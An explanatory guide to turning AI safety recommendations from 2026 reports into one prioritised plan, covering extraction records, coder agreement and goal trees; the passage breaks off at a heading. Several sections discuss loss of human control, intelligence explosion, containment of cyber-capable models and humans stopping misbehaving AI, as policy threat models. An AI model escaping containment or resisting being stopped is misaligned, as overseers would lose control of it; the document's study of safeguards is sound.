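# How to combine many expert AI safety recommendations into one prioritised plan

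## What is being combined, and what would count as one plan?

An AI safety recommendation proposes that someone, such as a company, a government or a research funder, take some action to make artificial intelligence safer. AI companies, public bodies, think tanks, academics and campaign groups publish many of these recommendations. They write for different readers, use different words for the same thing and give different amounts of detail. Anyone who wants to act on all this advice, such as a minister or a foundation, first has to turn it into a single plan.

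Three proposals current in 2026 show why it is difficult to combine recommendations. Many experts want a law that requires AI companies to report safety incidents to a public authority within days. Many want far more people working on how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Some want the United States, China and other states to agree on common limits for the most advanced systems. A government could back all three, but a legislature can pass a reporting rule in one session, while the research may take years and may fail, and the treaty needs the consent of rivals. Combining the proposals into one plan means deciding whether negotiators should wait until researchers know what a safe system looks like, and whether incident reports would give negotiators something they need. People who make these proposals sometimes explain how the items on their own list relate to one another,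 but rarely how they relate to the items on other people's lists.

A few terms recur in such documents. Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. Lawmakers set the threshold by the computing power used in training or by the size of the company. California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) describes the state's large frontier developers as "generally companies with substantial annual revenue" and notes that they must already publish a safety framework every year. In an independent audit, an outside organisation examines a developer's models and procedures against a standard and reports what it finds. Treaty verification covers the inspections, monitoring and technical devices that let each party to an agreement check that the others are keeping it.

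### Five example documents

Five documents from July to November 2026 make a usable test case because they are few enough to work through by hand and differ a good deal in author, intended audience and ambition.

*What would actually reduce AI risk*, a July 2026 essay by Benjamin Todd, sets out eleven priorities for readers who want to work on the problem, give money or lobby. Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, looked for points of agreement among the people he most respects in the field, and favoured measures that help, or at least do no harm, under many competing views of AI. His priorities include faster alignment research, an emergency off-switch, air filtration against engineered viruses and, as the last item, improving the list itself.

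*The Essential Convergence* (2026) also came out in July, from the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai. The 90-page report proposes a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks with five institutional pillars. It is addressed to governments, including those of countries that build no frontier models but control large markets, infrastructure or public purchasing. According to *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026), a note by ICT4Peace, which co-hosted the launch, the compact would set minimum safeguards, without a central global regulator, against two ultimate dangers: AI that enables weapons of mass destruction and an irreversible loss of human control.

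*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) is written mainly for the US Congress and federal agencies and contains 23 recommendations in seven areas. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, published it on 6 August. It responds to an open letter in which over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to prepare ways to "pace" automated AI research and development, meaning the use of AI systems to build better AI systems.

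CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that on 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter to developers and governments about models capable of cyberattacks. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekânın Öncülerinden Uyarı* (2026), a Turkish account of the letter, lists three main proposals: developers should keep such models in high-assurance containment, governments set up an international body to write standards for internet-connected models, and organisations report containment failures to that body and eventually to the public.

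The latest of the five is the California expert panel's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. Governor Gavin Newsom released it on 18 November, according to Random Lengths News. Its recommendations need legislative approval to become binding, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The report is therefore mainly addressed to the legislature. CalMatters, a non-profit newsroom, lists about a dozen proposals, including a state power to order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous system, licences for auditors, wider protection for whistleblowers and government limits on the use of AI to design AI.

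These numbers add up to a little over fifty proposals, but the total means little because the items counted differ in size and the documents overlap. Todd's second priority, making clear what AI can already do, contains at least four proposals: a standards body that tests models, a duty to report certain capabilities, better protection for whistleblowers, and more organisations that gather data. One of the 23 American recommendations is only that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, keep track of sales of US chips.

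The documents overlap most clearly on incident reporting, which four of the five include. The Strategic Foresight Group wants mandatory reports of serious incidents within about 72 hours, and the Free Press Journal gives as examples the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), harmful cyberattacks by AI and failures of biological safeguards. California's panel would cut the state's deadline for critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. The scientists want containment failures reported to an international registry. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, in which Fist, Khan and colleagues summarise their report, points to the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill of July 2026 that would give developers 72 hours to report an incident and require them to state whether it involved a model in internal use. Whether these count as one recommendation or four depends on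 what the reports are for. An emergency office that may have to order a shutdown needs reports within hours or days, while researchers who want to learn from past failures can wait longer but need more detail.

### A list, a summary of evidence and a plan

A goal is an outcome that the plan is supposed to reach, and a subgoal is a narrower outcome that helps to reach it. For example, "humans keep control of advanced AI systems" could be a goal, "governments learn of every serious containment failure within days" could be a subgoal under it, and California's 48-hour rule could be a recommendation that serves the subgoal. Many recommendations propose a mitigation, which is an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk. Others, such as Todd's recommendation to train civil servants who understand the technology, don't prevent accidents by themselves but make mitigations possible.

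A list of recommendations becomes a plan when it also has goals, an order, an owner for each action, and a reason to think that the actions together suffice.

By that test Todd has written a list, which is also what he calls it. He does supply goals, tying the priorities mainly to loss of control, concentration of power and engineered pandemics. He also gives some order, saying that alignment research should speed up before AI starts to speed up its own development. But he mostly doesn't name owners. He writes "We could create a third-party standards body", for example, without saying whether a legislature, a group of companies or a donor should start.

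The Institute for Progress report is much stronger on owners, because each of its 23 recommendations names the body that should act. It is weaker on order, because the numbering follows the seven subject areas and the report gives no timetable, although some items plainly have to wait for others. For example, three recommendations fall to an AI Verification Consortium, which a fourth asks the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to set up with industry. A further recommendation asks Congress to give the center at least $84 million a year. Officials could use such clues to work out a sequence themselves.

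Sufficiency is the hardest of the four. Fist and colleagues call their measures low-regret, a term for actions that do acceptably well whichever of several disputed views proves right, and they chose them by five criteria. A measure should

- target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research never becomes a danger;
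- avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a systematic disadvantage;
- avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

These are sensible filters for a government that does not know how large the risk is. But each applies to one measure at a time, and all five only limit a measure's downsides. A set of 23 measures could pass them all and still leave most of the danger in place. Fist and colleagues argue that their preferred form of pacing will be impossible without preparation now. This supports the claim that preparation is necessary, but does not show that these particular preparations would be enough.

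Todd says that no single solution guarantees a good outcome, and that every intervention on his list could make things worse. If he is right, planners can't prove that a set of actions will be enough. They can still state how far they expect the actions to reduce each risk, which assumptions those estimates depend on, and how much risk would remain. Critics could then challenge specific claims, and the plan's owners would have a reason to revise it when an assumption fails.

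A summary of evidence also lacks owners and an order, because its job is to establish what is true. The opening part of the Institute for Progress report is one example. Fist and colleagues examine the claims behind the employees' letter and find, for instance, that the evidence is split on whether partial automation already makes AI improve faster. Anthropic's benchmarking suggests a steeper trend since its recent Mythos models, while independent benchmarking by the research organisation Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. To get from findings like these to 23 recommendations for Congress, Fist and colleagues also had to judge that the possible harm is serious enough to justify preparing under uncertainty, and that a hasty political reaction later could produce worse policy. A reader who accepted all the findings but rejected either judgement could end up with a different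 list.

Waiting for better evidence has its own risks. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early risks entrenching ineffective policies and acting late leaves society exposed. California's 2025 disclosure law, SB 53, is partly an attempt to ease this dilemma by requiring companies to publish information that can inform later rules. A plan can therefore include gathering evidence as an action, with an owner and a date.

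### The steps from documents to plan

The work has six steps. Each uses the result of the one before, though a planner will often have to go back, for instance when two proposals that looked alike turn out to have different purposes.

1. Extract the recommendations. The planner separates the proposals in each document from the argument around them and rewrites each as a record, a standard form that states among other things the actor, the action, the deadline and the purpose. Without this step Todd's four proposals on what AI can already do would count as one item, on a par with the single item on chip sales.

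2. Map them to goals. Each record goes under the outcome or outcomes that it serves. A planner who skips this has no common measure for a research grant and a treaty, and will tend to compare them by how familiar or how popular they are.

3. Look for gaps, meaning goals that few or no recommendations serve. Otherwise the plan inherits whatever its sources left out: the California panel confined itself to catastrophic risk and the scientists to cyber-capable models, so a plan from those two documents alone would contain nothing on job losses or automated discrimination.

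4. Look for conflicts, and for recommendations that work only once another is in place. Todd prefers measures that avoid taking one side in a zero-sum competition, whereas seven of the 23 American recommendations are there to extend the US lead over China. If nobody notices such a clash, the plan may pay for actions that undo each other.

5. Weigh expert opinion, which includes asking who supports a proposal, who does not, and for what reasons. A planner who omits this can easily take a long list of signatures for a settled question; Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the October letter and has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures.

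6. Rank and schedule. The planner decides which actions matter most, which have to come first, who carries them out and by when. Without this step every item is a priority, and governments may sign an agreement to slow AI development before anyone has a way to verify that the others are keeping to it.

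## How are recommendations extracted and made comparable?

Mistakes made during extraction carry through to the finished plan. A planner can't rank a proposal that nobody collected. If two different proposals end up in one record, they get one owner and one deadline, and one of them may never be carried out.

Two teams have extracted AI recommendations on a large scale and described their methods. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), by Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, drew 831 mitigations from 13 documents. The second team is at the Institute for Progress (IFP), which also produced the American report among the example documents. Its *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) explains how IFP got from 10,068 public submissions on the administration's AI Action Plan to 4,784 recommendations.

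### Choosing the documents

The MIT team carried out a rapid evidence scan, a literature review that gives up some completeness for speed, to find public documents from 2023 to 2025 that set out a structured list or framework of mitigations. They followed the references in a first set of documents back to earlier works and searched for publications by high-profile authors and organisations. They then screened the candidates informally among themselves. They kept 13 documents, including the International AI Safety Report, guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a British government paper on frontier AI, a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and a Californian bill.

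The team acknowledge that this choice left a lot out. They did not search systematically, included only documents in English and excluded mitigations for particular sectors. Most of the 13 documents come from the United States, the EU or Britain, and they mainly concern organisations that develop or deploy the most capable models. Regulators, purchasers, users and affected communities get less attention. Requiring a structured framework also favours institutions that present their recommendations as lists, so an essay arguing for a treaty would probably not have qualified, however strong its case.

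IFP took its sources from a public consultation, so the government's question shaped the material before IFP read it. According to NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to*, the official page for the submissions, the government asked for priority actions to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and to spare companies unnecessarily burdensome requirements. Anyone who wanted an international slowdown had to fit that into an answer about American dominance. The consultation accepted submissions only from 6 February to 15 March 2025, and officials removed duplicates and submissions that didn't respond to the question.

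IFP then excluded the 9,313 submissions from individuals, about 93% of the total. Around 95% of these concerned AI and copyright, and IFP judged over 90% of them extremely short and without substance. It kept the 721 submissions from organisations and extracted an average of six to seven recommendations from each. This is a sensible way to find worked-out policy ideas, but the resulting database mostly reflects people whose employers pay them to write to governments. Individuals' concerns, often about AI's effect on artists, can enter the database only through an organisation that shares them.

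A planner can limit this bias by writing down the selection rule before reading, then listing which authors, addressees and languages the rule leaves out. None of the five example documents comes from an AI company or from China, although a plan based on them would require substantial action from both.

### Deciding what counts and writing the record

The next step is to decide which passages in each document are recommendations. The MIT team took an item only if it met the definition of a mitigation, but it still included items such as "safety culture", "avoiding hype" and testimony to policymakers, and later found no category for them. A safety culture is a condition of an organisation. It becomes a recommendation when an author says who should do what to bring it about, for example that a company's board should commission an anonymous staff survey every year.

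Descriptions of existing practice cause more trouble. Much of the Strategic Foresight Group's report on a global compact describes what governments already do, and ICT4Peace presents this description as one of the report's main contributions. The report's executive summary mentions safety testing before deployment as one of the tools that several jurisdictions are trying out, but the Free Press Journal calls the same idea one of the report's strongest recommendations. A workable rule for coders, the people who mark up the text, is to extract an action only if the author endorses it, not if the author merely reports that someone takes it.

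Each passage that passes becomes a record with seven fields.

- **Actor:** the person or body that should act. If the author names nobody, the field says so.
- **Action:** what the actor should do. The coder keeps the author's verb, because "require", "allow" and "consider" ask for different things.
- **Object:** what the action applies to, such as all AI models or only those above a certain size.
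- **Condition:** when the action applies, for instance before release or after an incident.
- **Deadline:** the date by which the actor should act, if there is one.
- **Purpose:** the outcome that the author expects from the action.
- **Source:** the exact words, where they stand, the date, the authors and the status of the document, such as draft, bill or law.

The MIT database records only an identifier, a name and a description for each mitigation, with the name and description in the original words where possible. This was enough for the team to sort mitigations into a taxonomy, but a planner would need more. For example, the team reports that authors use "red teaming", the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses, for work by different actors, with different methods and for different reasons. A database that stored only the name would make all of this look like one recommendation.

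IFP recorded the actor, which it calls the assignee. Of the recommendations that named one, about 10% went to the Executive Office of the President, 7% to the National Science Foundation and 6% to NIST. An official at one of these bodies can therefore find all the recommendations addressed to it, whereas doing so in the MIT database requires rereading the descriptions.

The purpose field is often the hardest to fill. Four of the 13 MIT documents don't connect any of their combined 71 mitigations to a risk, even implicitly. A coder can usually guess the purpose, but should label it as a guess. Otherwise a planner may reject a recommendation for failing to achieve something its author never intended.

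The source field matters most when accounts of the same document disagree. In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a press release, the Governor of California promises baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow". UA.News, relaying a report by the Anadolu news agency, limits the standards to major developers of advanced models, as does Wiblin in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode. A small start-up would be covered only under the press release's version. If the record keeps the wording and its source, a planner can notice the difference and settle it before telling anyone what the panel wants.

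### Splitting, merging and choosing a level of detail

Authors often put several proposals in one sentence. For example, one bullet point in the Governor of California's press release combines wider incident reporting, a duty on companies to develop verified shutdown protocols, and a state power to order a shutdown. The legislature could pass any of these without the others, and companies would carry out one while officials carried out another. The coder should split a passage if its parts could be adopted separately or if different actors would carry them out, and should note that the parts were proposed together.

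Splitting a plan into separate recommendations also shows more accurately who supports what. Wiblin notes that when California's incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, welcomed the panel's report, he named standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority. He didn't mention the proposed cap on how much computing power companies may use to have AI do AI research. A single record for "the California plan" would count him as a supporter of the cap.

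Coders can also split recommendations too finely. The NIST guidance supplied 203 mitigations and the British paper 170, so these two documents make up 45% of the MIT database. The Californian bill supplied 10. Five of the documents, among them the International AI Safety Report and the EU draft code, supplied 87 mitigations in total, as many as the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. The index may divide its advice into smaller units, so the equal counts don't mean that it contains as much useful advice as the other five combined.

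To decide whether to merge two records, the coder can ask what would remain undone in the second if the actor carried out the first in full, then ask the same question in reverse. If nothing would remain in either direction, the records are duplicates and can be merged into one that carries both sources. If only one record covers the other, the coder should link them as stricter and looser versions of one rule. For example, a company that reports incidents within 48 hours also meets a 72-hour deadline for the same incidents, but meeting the 72-hour deadline doesn't guarantee meeting the 48-hour one. If something would remain undone in both directions, the records stay separate.

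Neither team merged records in this way. The counts for the 13 MIT documents add up to exactly 831, which suggests that a measure found in two documents appears twice. IFP did group recommendations that it thought called for fundamentally similar actions, but its groups are broad. One covers tests "conducted by frontier model developers and/or third-party auditors", and another covers rules "requiring/allowing" laboratories to disclose security breaches. These groups are fine for an overview of what people wrote about, but they hide choices a legislator has to make between developers and auditors, and between requiring and allowing disclosure. The topic tags are broader still. Of the 194 recommendations on export controls, most would strengthen the controls or make them more effective, but many others would loosen or simplify them.

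The records should also have about the same level of detail. Each should describe a measure specific enough that a planner could ask a particular actor to carry it out and check a year later whether it had happened. Todd's second priority, "Make it clear what AI can already do", is too general for that, so it becomes a candidate goal. Minor details, such as the reporting form an auditor uses, go into the record of the measure they belong to.

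### An example: independent testing

Todd's essay, the Strategic Foresight Group's report and the California panel's report all recommend testing advanced models for danger, but the records show why the likely summary, "all three recommend independent testing", is not quite accurate. In the table, a FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the number of FLOPs used in training is a common measure of a model's size. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems.

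| Field | Todd | Strategic Foresight Group | California panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Nobody in particular ("we") | Governments; no tester named | State legislature, state regulators and licensed testing organisations |
| Action | Create a third-party standards body that tests models and publishes the results | Have models undergo safety testing | Require independent testing against standards set by the state |
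| Object | The latest models | Advanced models; 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOPs suggested as a reference point for extra safety measures | Models from major developers (from all developers, in the press release) |
| Condition | None | Before public release | Throughout training, development and deployment |
| Deadline | None | None in the summary or press accounts | None in the press release; needs a new law |
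| Purpose | Stop companies from starting an intelligence explosion or creating dangerous capabilities in secret | Prevent AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction and irreversible loss of human control | Check that developers meet the standards, and reduce the risk of catastrophe |
| Source | Essay, second priority | Executive summary; Free Press Journal; ICT4Peace | Press release; CalMatters; UA.News; Wiblin |

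All three sources agree that someone should test the most capable models for danger, so this can be one record with three sources. Only Todd and the California panel say the tester should be independent of the developer. Neither the Strategic Foresight Group's executive summary nor the Free Press Journal's account specifies who should do the testing, so a company that tested its own model might satisfy the recommendation. The newspaper mentions a similar arrangement, a voluntary US framework under which developers give their models to the government for review before launch. The government would be an outside reviewer, but hardly the kind of third-party body Todd describes. Independent testing therefore gets its own record, with two sources.

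The three also differ on when testing happens. A test before public release doesn't cover a model that a company uses only for its own research, which is the case Todd worries about. If a planner merged the records and then adopted the Strategic Foresight Group's version, the testing rule would not serve Todd's purpose. California's version, which starts during training, would cover this case if the testers get enough access.

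The proposals also differ in what happens to the results. Todd wants the testing body to publish them. In California, UA.News reports, the licensed organisations would hand unredacted findings to regulators, so the public would learn nothing unless the state decided to publish. But Wiblin explains that companies there would have to prove that they comply, and that a court could make further development of a model conditional on such proof. Todd's body could only embarrass a company, although he separately suggests rules that require companies to report certain capabilities. Publishing results and enforcing standards are therefore two more records, with one source each, and a legislature could adopt both.

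Some of the Californian details also deserve their own records. According to CalMatters, the panel suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire them. Rif Saurous, who works at the evaluation non-profit METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, and assigning auditors is meant to reduce that pressure. A planner who likes Todd's standards body could adopt this measure as well, because a body that depends on companies for access may come under the same pressure.

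The record should also include how much of the proposal is already law. Governor Newsom had recently signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. The legislature mainly still has to make the tests compulsory and give the state the powers to run the system. Without this information, a planner might assign someone to build a registry that the state is already building.

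### Checking whether two coders agree

Most of these decisions leave room for judgement, so two people should make at least some of them separately and compare. The obvious measure is the share of cases in which they agree. It can be badly misleading, because two people who tick boxes at random will also agree some of the time. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction, now called Cohen's kappa:

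κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two coders each mark 50 of the same 100 sentences as recommendations, and they make the same decision on 80. By chance, both would say yes to a quarter of the sentences (0.5 × 0.5) and no to another quarter, so pₑ is 0.5. Kappa is then (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, which means the coders achieved 60% of the agreement that was possible beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

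Correcting for chance agreement matters a lot in extraction because most sentences in a policy document contain no recommendations. Suppose each coder marks only 10 of the 100 sentences, and they choose entirely different ones. They disagree on those 20 sentences and agree that the other 80 contain no recommendation, so observed agreement is again 80%, even though they found no recommendations in common. Chance agreement is now 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and kappa is about −0.11.

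Calculating kappa requires a fixed list of units that both coders judge. These can be sentences or paragraphs for extraction and pairs of records for merging. For sorting into categories, they are the records themselves. It makes sense to calculate kappa separately for each task, since coders may agree easily on what is a recommendation and hardly at all on which recommendations are the same. When kappa is low, the coders should review their disagreements, clarify the rule and try again on documents they haven't read. Better agreement on the same documents may only show that they remember the discussion.

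Coders can have a high kappa and still be wrong. If both mistakenly think that the Strategic Foresight Group asked for independent testers, they agree perfectly but the record is false. In their trial of language models, Saeri and colleagues had several authors cross-check the results for consistency, but they report no kappa. So it is hard to tell how much the 831 mitigations would differ if another team had extracted them.

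### Why counting mentions misleads

Saeri and colleagues warn that how often a mitigation appears doesn't necessarily reflect its importance. One reason is that their source documents vary in length, so longer ones can contribute more mitigations. In the MIT database, 127 mitigations concern testing and auditing, more than in any other subcategory. Counting documents instead of mitigations removes the distortion from length, and 12 of the 13 documents still mention testing or auditing.

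But some of the 12 share authors, so they are not 12 separate judgements. The MIT paper's reference list shows that Stephen Casper, Rishi Bommasani and Ben Garfinkel all helped write the International AI Safety Report. Casper also helped write a paper on evidence-based AI policy, Bommasani a study of mitigations for systemic risks, and Garfinkel a 2023 survey of expert opinion. Noemi Dreksler helped write both the survey and the study of mitigations. These four people connect four of the 13 documents.

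California's reports overlap as well. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists Gillian Hadfield and Yoshua Bengio among the reviewers of its draft. Hadfield then sat on the 2026 panel, and Bengio was the lead author of the international report and signed the scientists' letter of October 2026. CalMatters notes that the 2025 report had already called for independent outside evaluation. The 2026 panel's renewed recommendation shows that the idea has lasted, but it adds less support than the same recommendation from people with no connection to the first report.

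Documents can also depend on each other without sharing an author. A working group may take a proposal from a well-known report because it seems established, and the next group may then cite both. This is probably more common in the MIT team's set because they followed references backwards, which finds only documents that others in the collection cite. Removing exact duplicates, as officials did with the comments on the US action plan, doesn't catch fifty organisations that each put the same template into their own words.

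A planner can use the authors, funders, reviewers and citations already listed in the source field to identify closely connected documents, and count each group of them once. For a recommendation such as testing, the planner can report the number of mentions, documents and separate groups. If 127 mentions come from 12 documents, and those documents form, say, six groups, readers can see how much of the apparent support came from repetition.

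### What language models can do

IFP, a think tank, used AI to extract the recommendations from the submissions. This let it publish a searchable database within a week of the government releasing the submissions. IFP doesn't say how often the extraction went wrong, so it's safer to read the original submission before relying on an entry.

Saeri and colleagues tested whether language models could extract mitigations from documents by comparing the models' results with an author's manual extraction from the same documents. The models sometimes made up mitigations, combined several into one or left some out. The team concluded that they couldn't rely on models to automate extraction, and did it by hand. Models were more useful for suggesting which category a mitigation belonged to, with a reason, because an author reviewed every suggestion and accepted or changed it. The paper describes the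 kinds of error but gives no error rates. It dates from December 2025, and newer models may do better.

Each of these errors needs a different check. Invented recommendations are the easiest to catch, because the model has to supply an exact quotation with every record and a simple program can search the document for it. A record that combines several proposals will pass that test, so a person has to apply the question about splitting. Omissions are the most dangerous, because nothing in the output shows that something is missing. The only way to find them is to have people extract the recommendations from a random sample of the documents. If they find 60 recommendations and the model found 54 of those, it missed 10%, and it has probably missed a similar share in the other documents.

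Results from medicine are more encouraging. Cao, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Automation of systematic reviews with large language models*, tested a system that screens medical studies and extracts data from them. It extracted data with 93.1% accuracy, against 79.7% for human reviewers, and in screening it found 96.7% of the relevant studies, against 81.7% for the humans. Extraction by hand, which the MIT team used as their standard, therefore has errors of its own. But a medical reviewer usually knows in advance what to look for, such as the number of patients in each group, while someone extracting recommendations first has to decide how many a paragraph contains. The MIT team's models sometimes failed at this step.

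The British government's Consult tool does something closer to IFP's work, since it sorts free-text answers to public consultations into themes. Its first live use, in 2025, was on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Its average F1 score was 0.76 when measured against officials' judgements. F1 combines the share of the tool's labels that were correct with the share of correct labels that it found, and the maximum is 1. A score of 0.76 may well be enough to tell a minister what most respondents care about, but a plan needs each record to be more reliable, because an error in the actor field can send a task to a body that has no power to carry it out.

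## How can a reporting rule, a research programme and a treaty serve the same goals?

A treaty and a research grant have different actors, costs and deadlines, and the main thing they can share is a purpose. A set of records doesn't show that connection, but planners can show it in a goal tree, a diagram with the outcomes people ultimately want at the top, narrower outcomes below them and recommendations at the bottom.

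*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., September 2026) makes a good test because it contains all three kinds of proposal. It discusses what governments should do in case AI systems take over AI research and progress suddenly accelerates. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The paper proposes that governments consider making companies report how they divide their research budgets, including the computing power that goes to AI systems doing research. It also names alignment research as a possible priority for public support, and proposes that governments prepare ways to verify domestic or international agreements to pace AI progress.

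### Working upward from a recommendation

In *Value-Focused Thinking*, an article for oil and gas engineers, the decision analyst Ralph Keeney distinguishes two kinds of objective. A fundamental objective matters in itself, while a means objective matters only because it helps to achieve a fundamental one. To tell them apart, Keeney suggests asking why each objective matters. In his example, a company planning an oil pipeline wants its workers to follow safety procedures because this ensures sound construction, which prevents accidents and therefore deaths. Preventing deaths is the fundamental objective, because it needs no further reason.

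The disclosure rule would require companies to report how much they spend on staff, on computing power for experiments and on computing power for AI researchers. Chan and colleagues say these figures are necessary for estimating the returns to research effort, or *r*. Once AI systems do all the research, each improvement adds to the AI workforce, but further improvements also become harder to find. If *r* is below 1, the growing difficulty outweighs the larger workforce and progress fades. If *r* is exactly 1, progress continues at the same rate, and if *r* is above 1, progress speeds up for as long as *r* stays there.

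The central estimates of *r* that Chan and colleagues cite range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three fields of AI research, with substantial uncertainty. If *r* stayed at these levels and nothing else held progress back, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. People would then have much less time to notice and correct dangerous behaviour, and could lose control of AI systems that might then marginalise or kill them.

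Critics can dispute each answer. For instance, Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed. They say the limited data suggest that software improvements alone can't cause an intelligence explosion if experiments need proportionally more computing power as models grow. A critic who expects this could accept the rest of the chain and still see no need for a treaty. They should probably still support the disclosure rule, since the figures would help to settle the question.

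A chain can also branch, because one goal may serve several higher ones. Most goal trees are really networks for this reason. In Keeney's example, fewer accidents save lives and also keep the pipeline running, which brings in revenue. Disclosure can also serve more than one goal. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, whom the blogger Zvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argues that the public and policymakers can't make democratic decisions about AI without the necessary information. So someone who values democratic control for its own sake has a reason to want disclosure even if *r* turns out to be low.

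*Techniques for Generating/Eliciting a Hierarchy or Network of Objectives* (2018) lists four questions that the decision theorists Clemen and Reilly recommend for organising objectives. "Why is that important?" leads from a means to the end it serves, and "How can this objective be achieved?" leads from an end to its means. "What do you mean by that?" leads from a whole objective to its parts, and "Of what more general objective is this an aspect?" leads from a part to the whole. If "humans keep control of AI" means that people can correct an AI system and can shut it down, then a plan that secures both parts has secured control. Achieving a means doesn't guarantee the end in the same way, because people could lose control of AI even if every company reported its computing power on time.

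When to stop asking these questions depends partly on who is asking. According to a chapter-by-chapter summary of Keeney's book *Value-Focused Thinking*, the end in one decision is a means in another. An official who runs an incident office can treat "reports arrive within 48 hours" as the end, but the legislature that pays for the office can't. Human control of AI is harder to classify as a means or an end. Some people want it only because they think uncontrolled AI would kill them, while others would object to losing control even to a system that treated everyone well. The planner should write down which view the plan takes, because a benevolent AI that nobody could switch off would be a success on the first view and a failure on the second.

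Stopping too early tends to leave whatever is easiest to measure at the top of the tree. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*, Keeney gives the example of air pollution standards, whose designers usually looked at parts per million of each pollutant. If asked what they cared about, the people affected would have named health, visibility and jobs. AI policy similarly tends to focus on computing power, which regulators can count in FLOPs but nobody values for itself.

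People also overlook goals. *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) reports that individuals often fail to name up to half of the objectives they later accept as important, even in decisions with serious consequences for themselves. Keeney recommends that each person write a list alone and then try to double its length before the lists are combined, because people in a group tend to fix on one another's ideas. An AI safety plan is especially likely to omit the benefits of AI, since its sources are about danger. Chan and colleagues say that an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades. Without a goal such as "people benefit from AI soon", delaying those cures would not count against a treaty.

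### Working downward from a goal

Working up from existing recommendations finds only the goals they happen to serve, so the planner also starts with the top goal and asks what must be true for it to be met. Requirements engineers, who work out what software must do before anyone writes it, call this goal refinement. They connect a goal to its subgoals with an AND branch if all of them must hold, or an OR branch if any one is enough.

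Suppose the goal is that humans keep control of AI systems while companies automate AI research. A first attempt might be an AND branch with three subgoals:

- Governments know how far the automation has gone.
- The AI systems doing the research pursue the aims their developers intend, OR people notice and stop them when they don't.
- AI improves no faster than people can check it, because progress slows by itself, OR companies hold back voluntarily, OR governments agree on limits and enforce them.

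To test an AND branch, the planner imagines that every subgoal holds and looks for a way the goal could still fail. For example, a criminal group could steal a model and run it without the company's safeguards, so the branch needs a fourth subgoal, that nobody steals the most capable models. The planner should also remove any subgoal that the goal could be met without, and check that all the subgoals can hold at the same time.

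Some branches contain facts about the world that no one chooses. If *r* is below 1, AI progress slows by itself and the third subgoal may need no treaty. Reporting computing power doesn't slow progress, but it is useful because it shows which of the OR branches the plan needs.

Uncertainty also affects the two kinds of branch differently. If each of the four subgoals independently has an 80% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all four is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. Having alternatives raises the chance of success. If the three ways of limiting the pace have chances of 20%, 10% and 30%, also independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7), or about 50%. These chances are invented, and the real ones are unlikely to be independent. Competition makes companies reluctant to hold back and governments reluctant to agree on limits, so these two approaches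 may well fail together, which would bring the chance that at least one of the three works below 50%.

Refinement can stop when each lowest-level goal could be the responsibility of a single actor. A national regulator could be responsible for "companies report their research computing power every quarter", but no single actor could be responsible for "AI improves no faster than people can check it". Oppla, a European platform for nature-based solutions, advises that a set of objectives should cover every relevant issue but be short enough to use, and that the right level of detail depends on the aims of the analysis.

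Much of the useful argument is about what the think tank Rethink Priorities called "intermediate goals" in a survey in October and November 2022. It defined these as goals for reducing extreme AI risk that are more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular intervention. Its examples from global health and development were better or cheaper malaria vaccines and higher literacy in sub-Saharan Africa. Making automated AI research visible to governments is an intermediate goal, and a quarterly reporting duty is an intervention that serves it.

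The survey asked 229 people with relevant knowledge about 53 possible intermediate goals, and 107 replied. Rethink Priorities regarded a lack of strategic clarity as a key bottleneck in the field, and intermediate goals are a sensible place to look for that clarity. Almost everyone wants to avoid catastrophe, so asking about the top goal reveals little, while asking about one clause in a bill may reveal only opinions about its wording. The list predates ChatGPT, and the survey team has since said that current readers may notice some odd omissions.

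### A taxonomy built on goals

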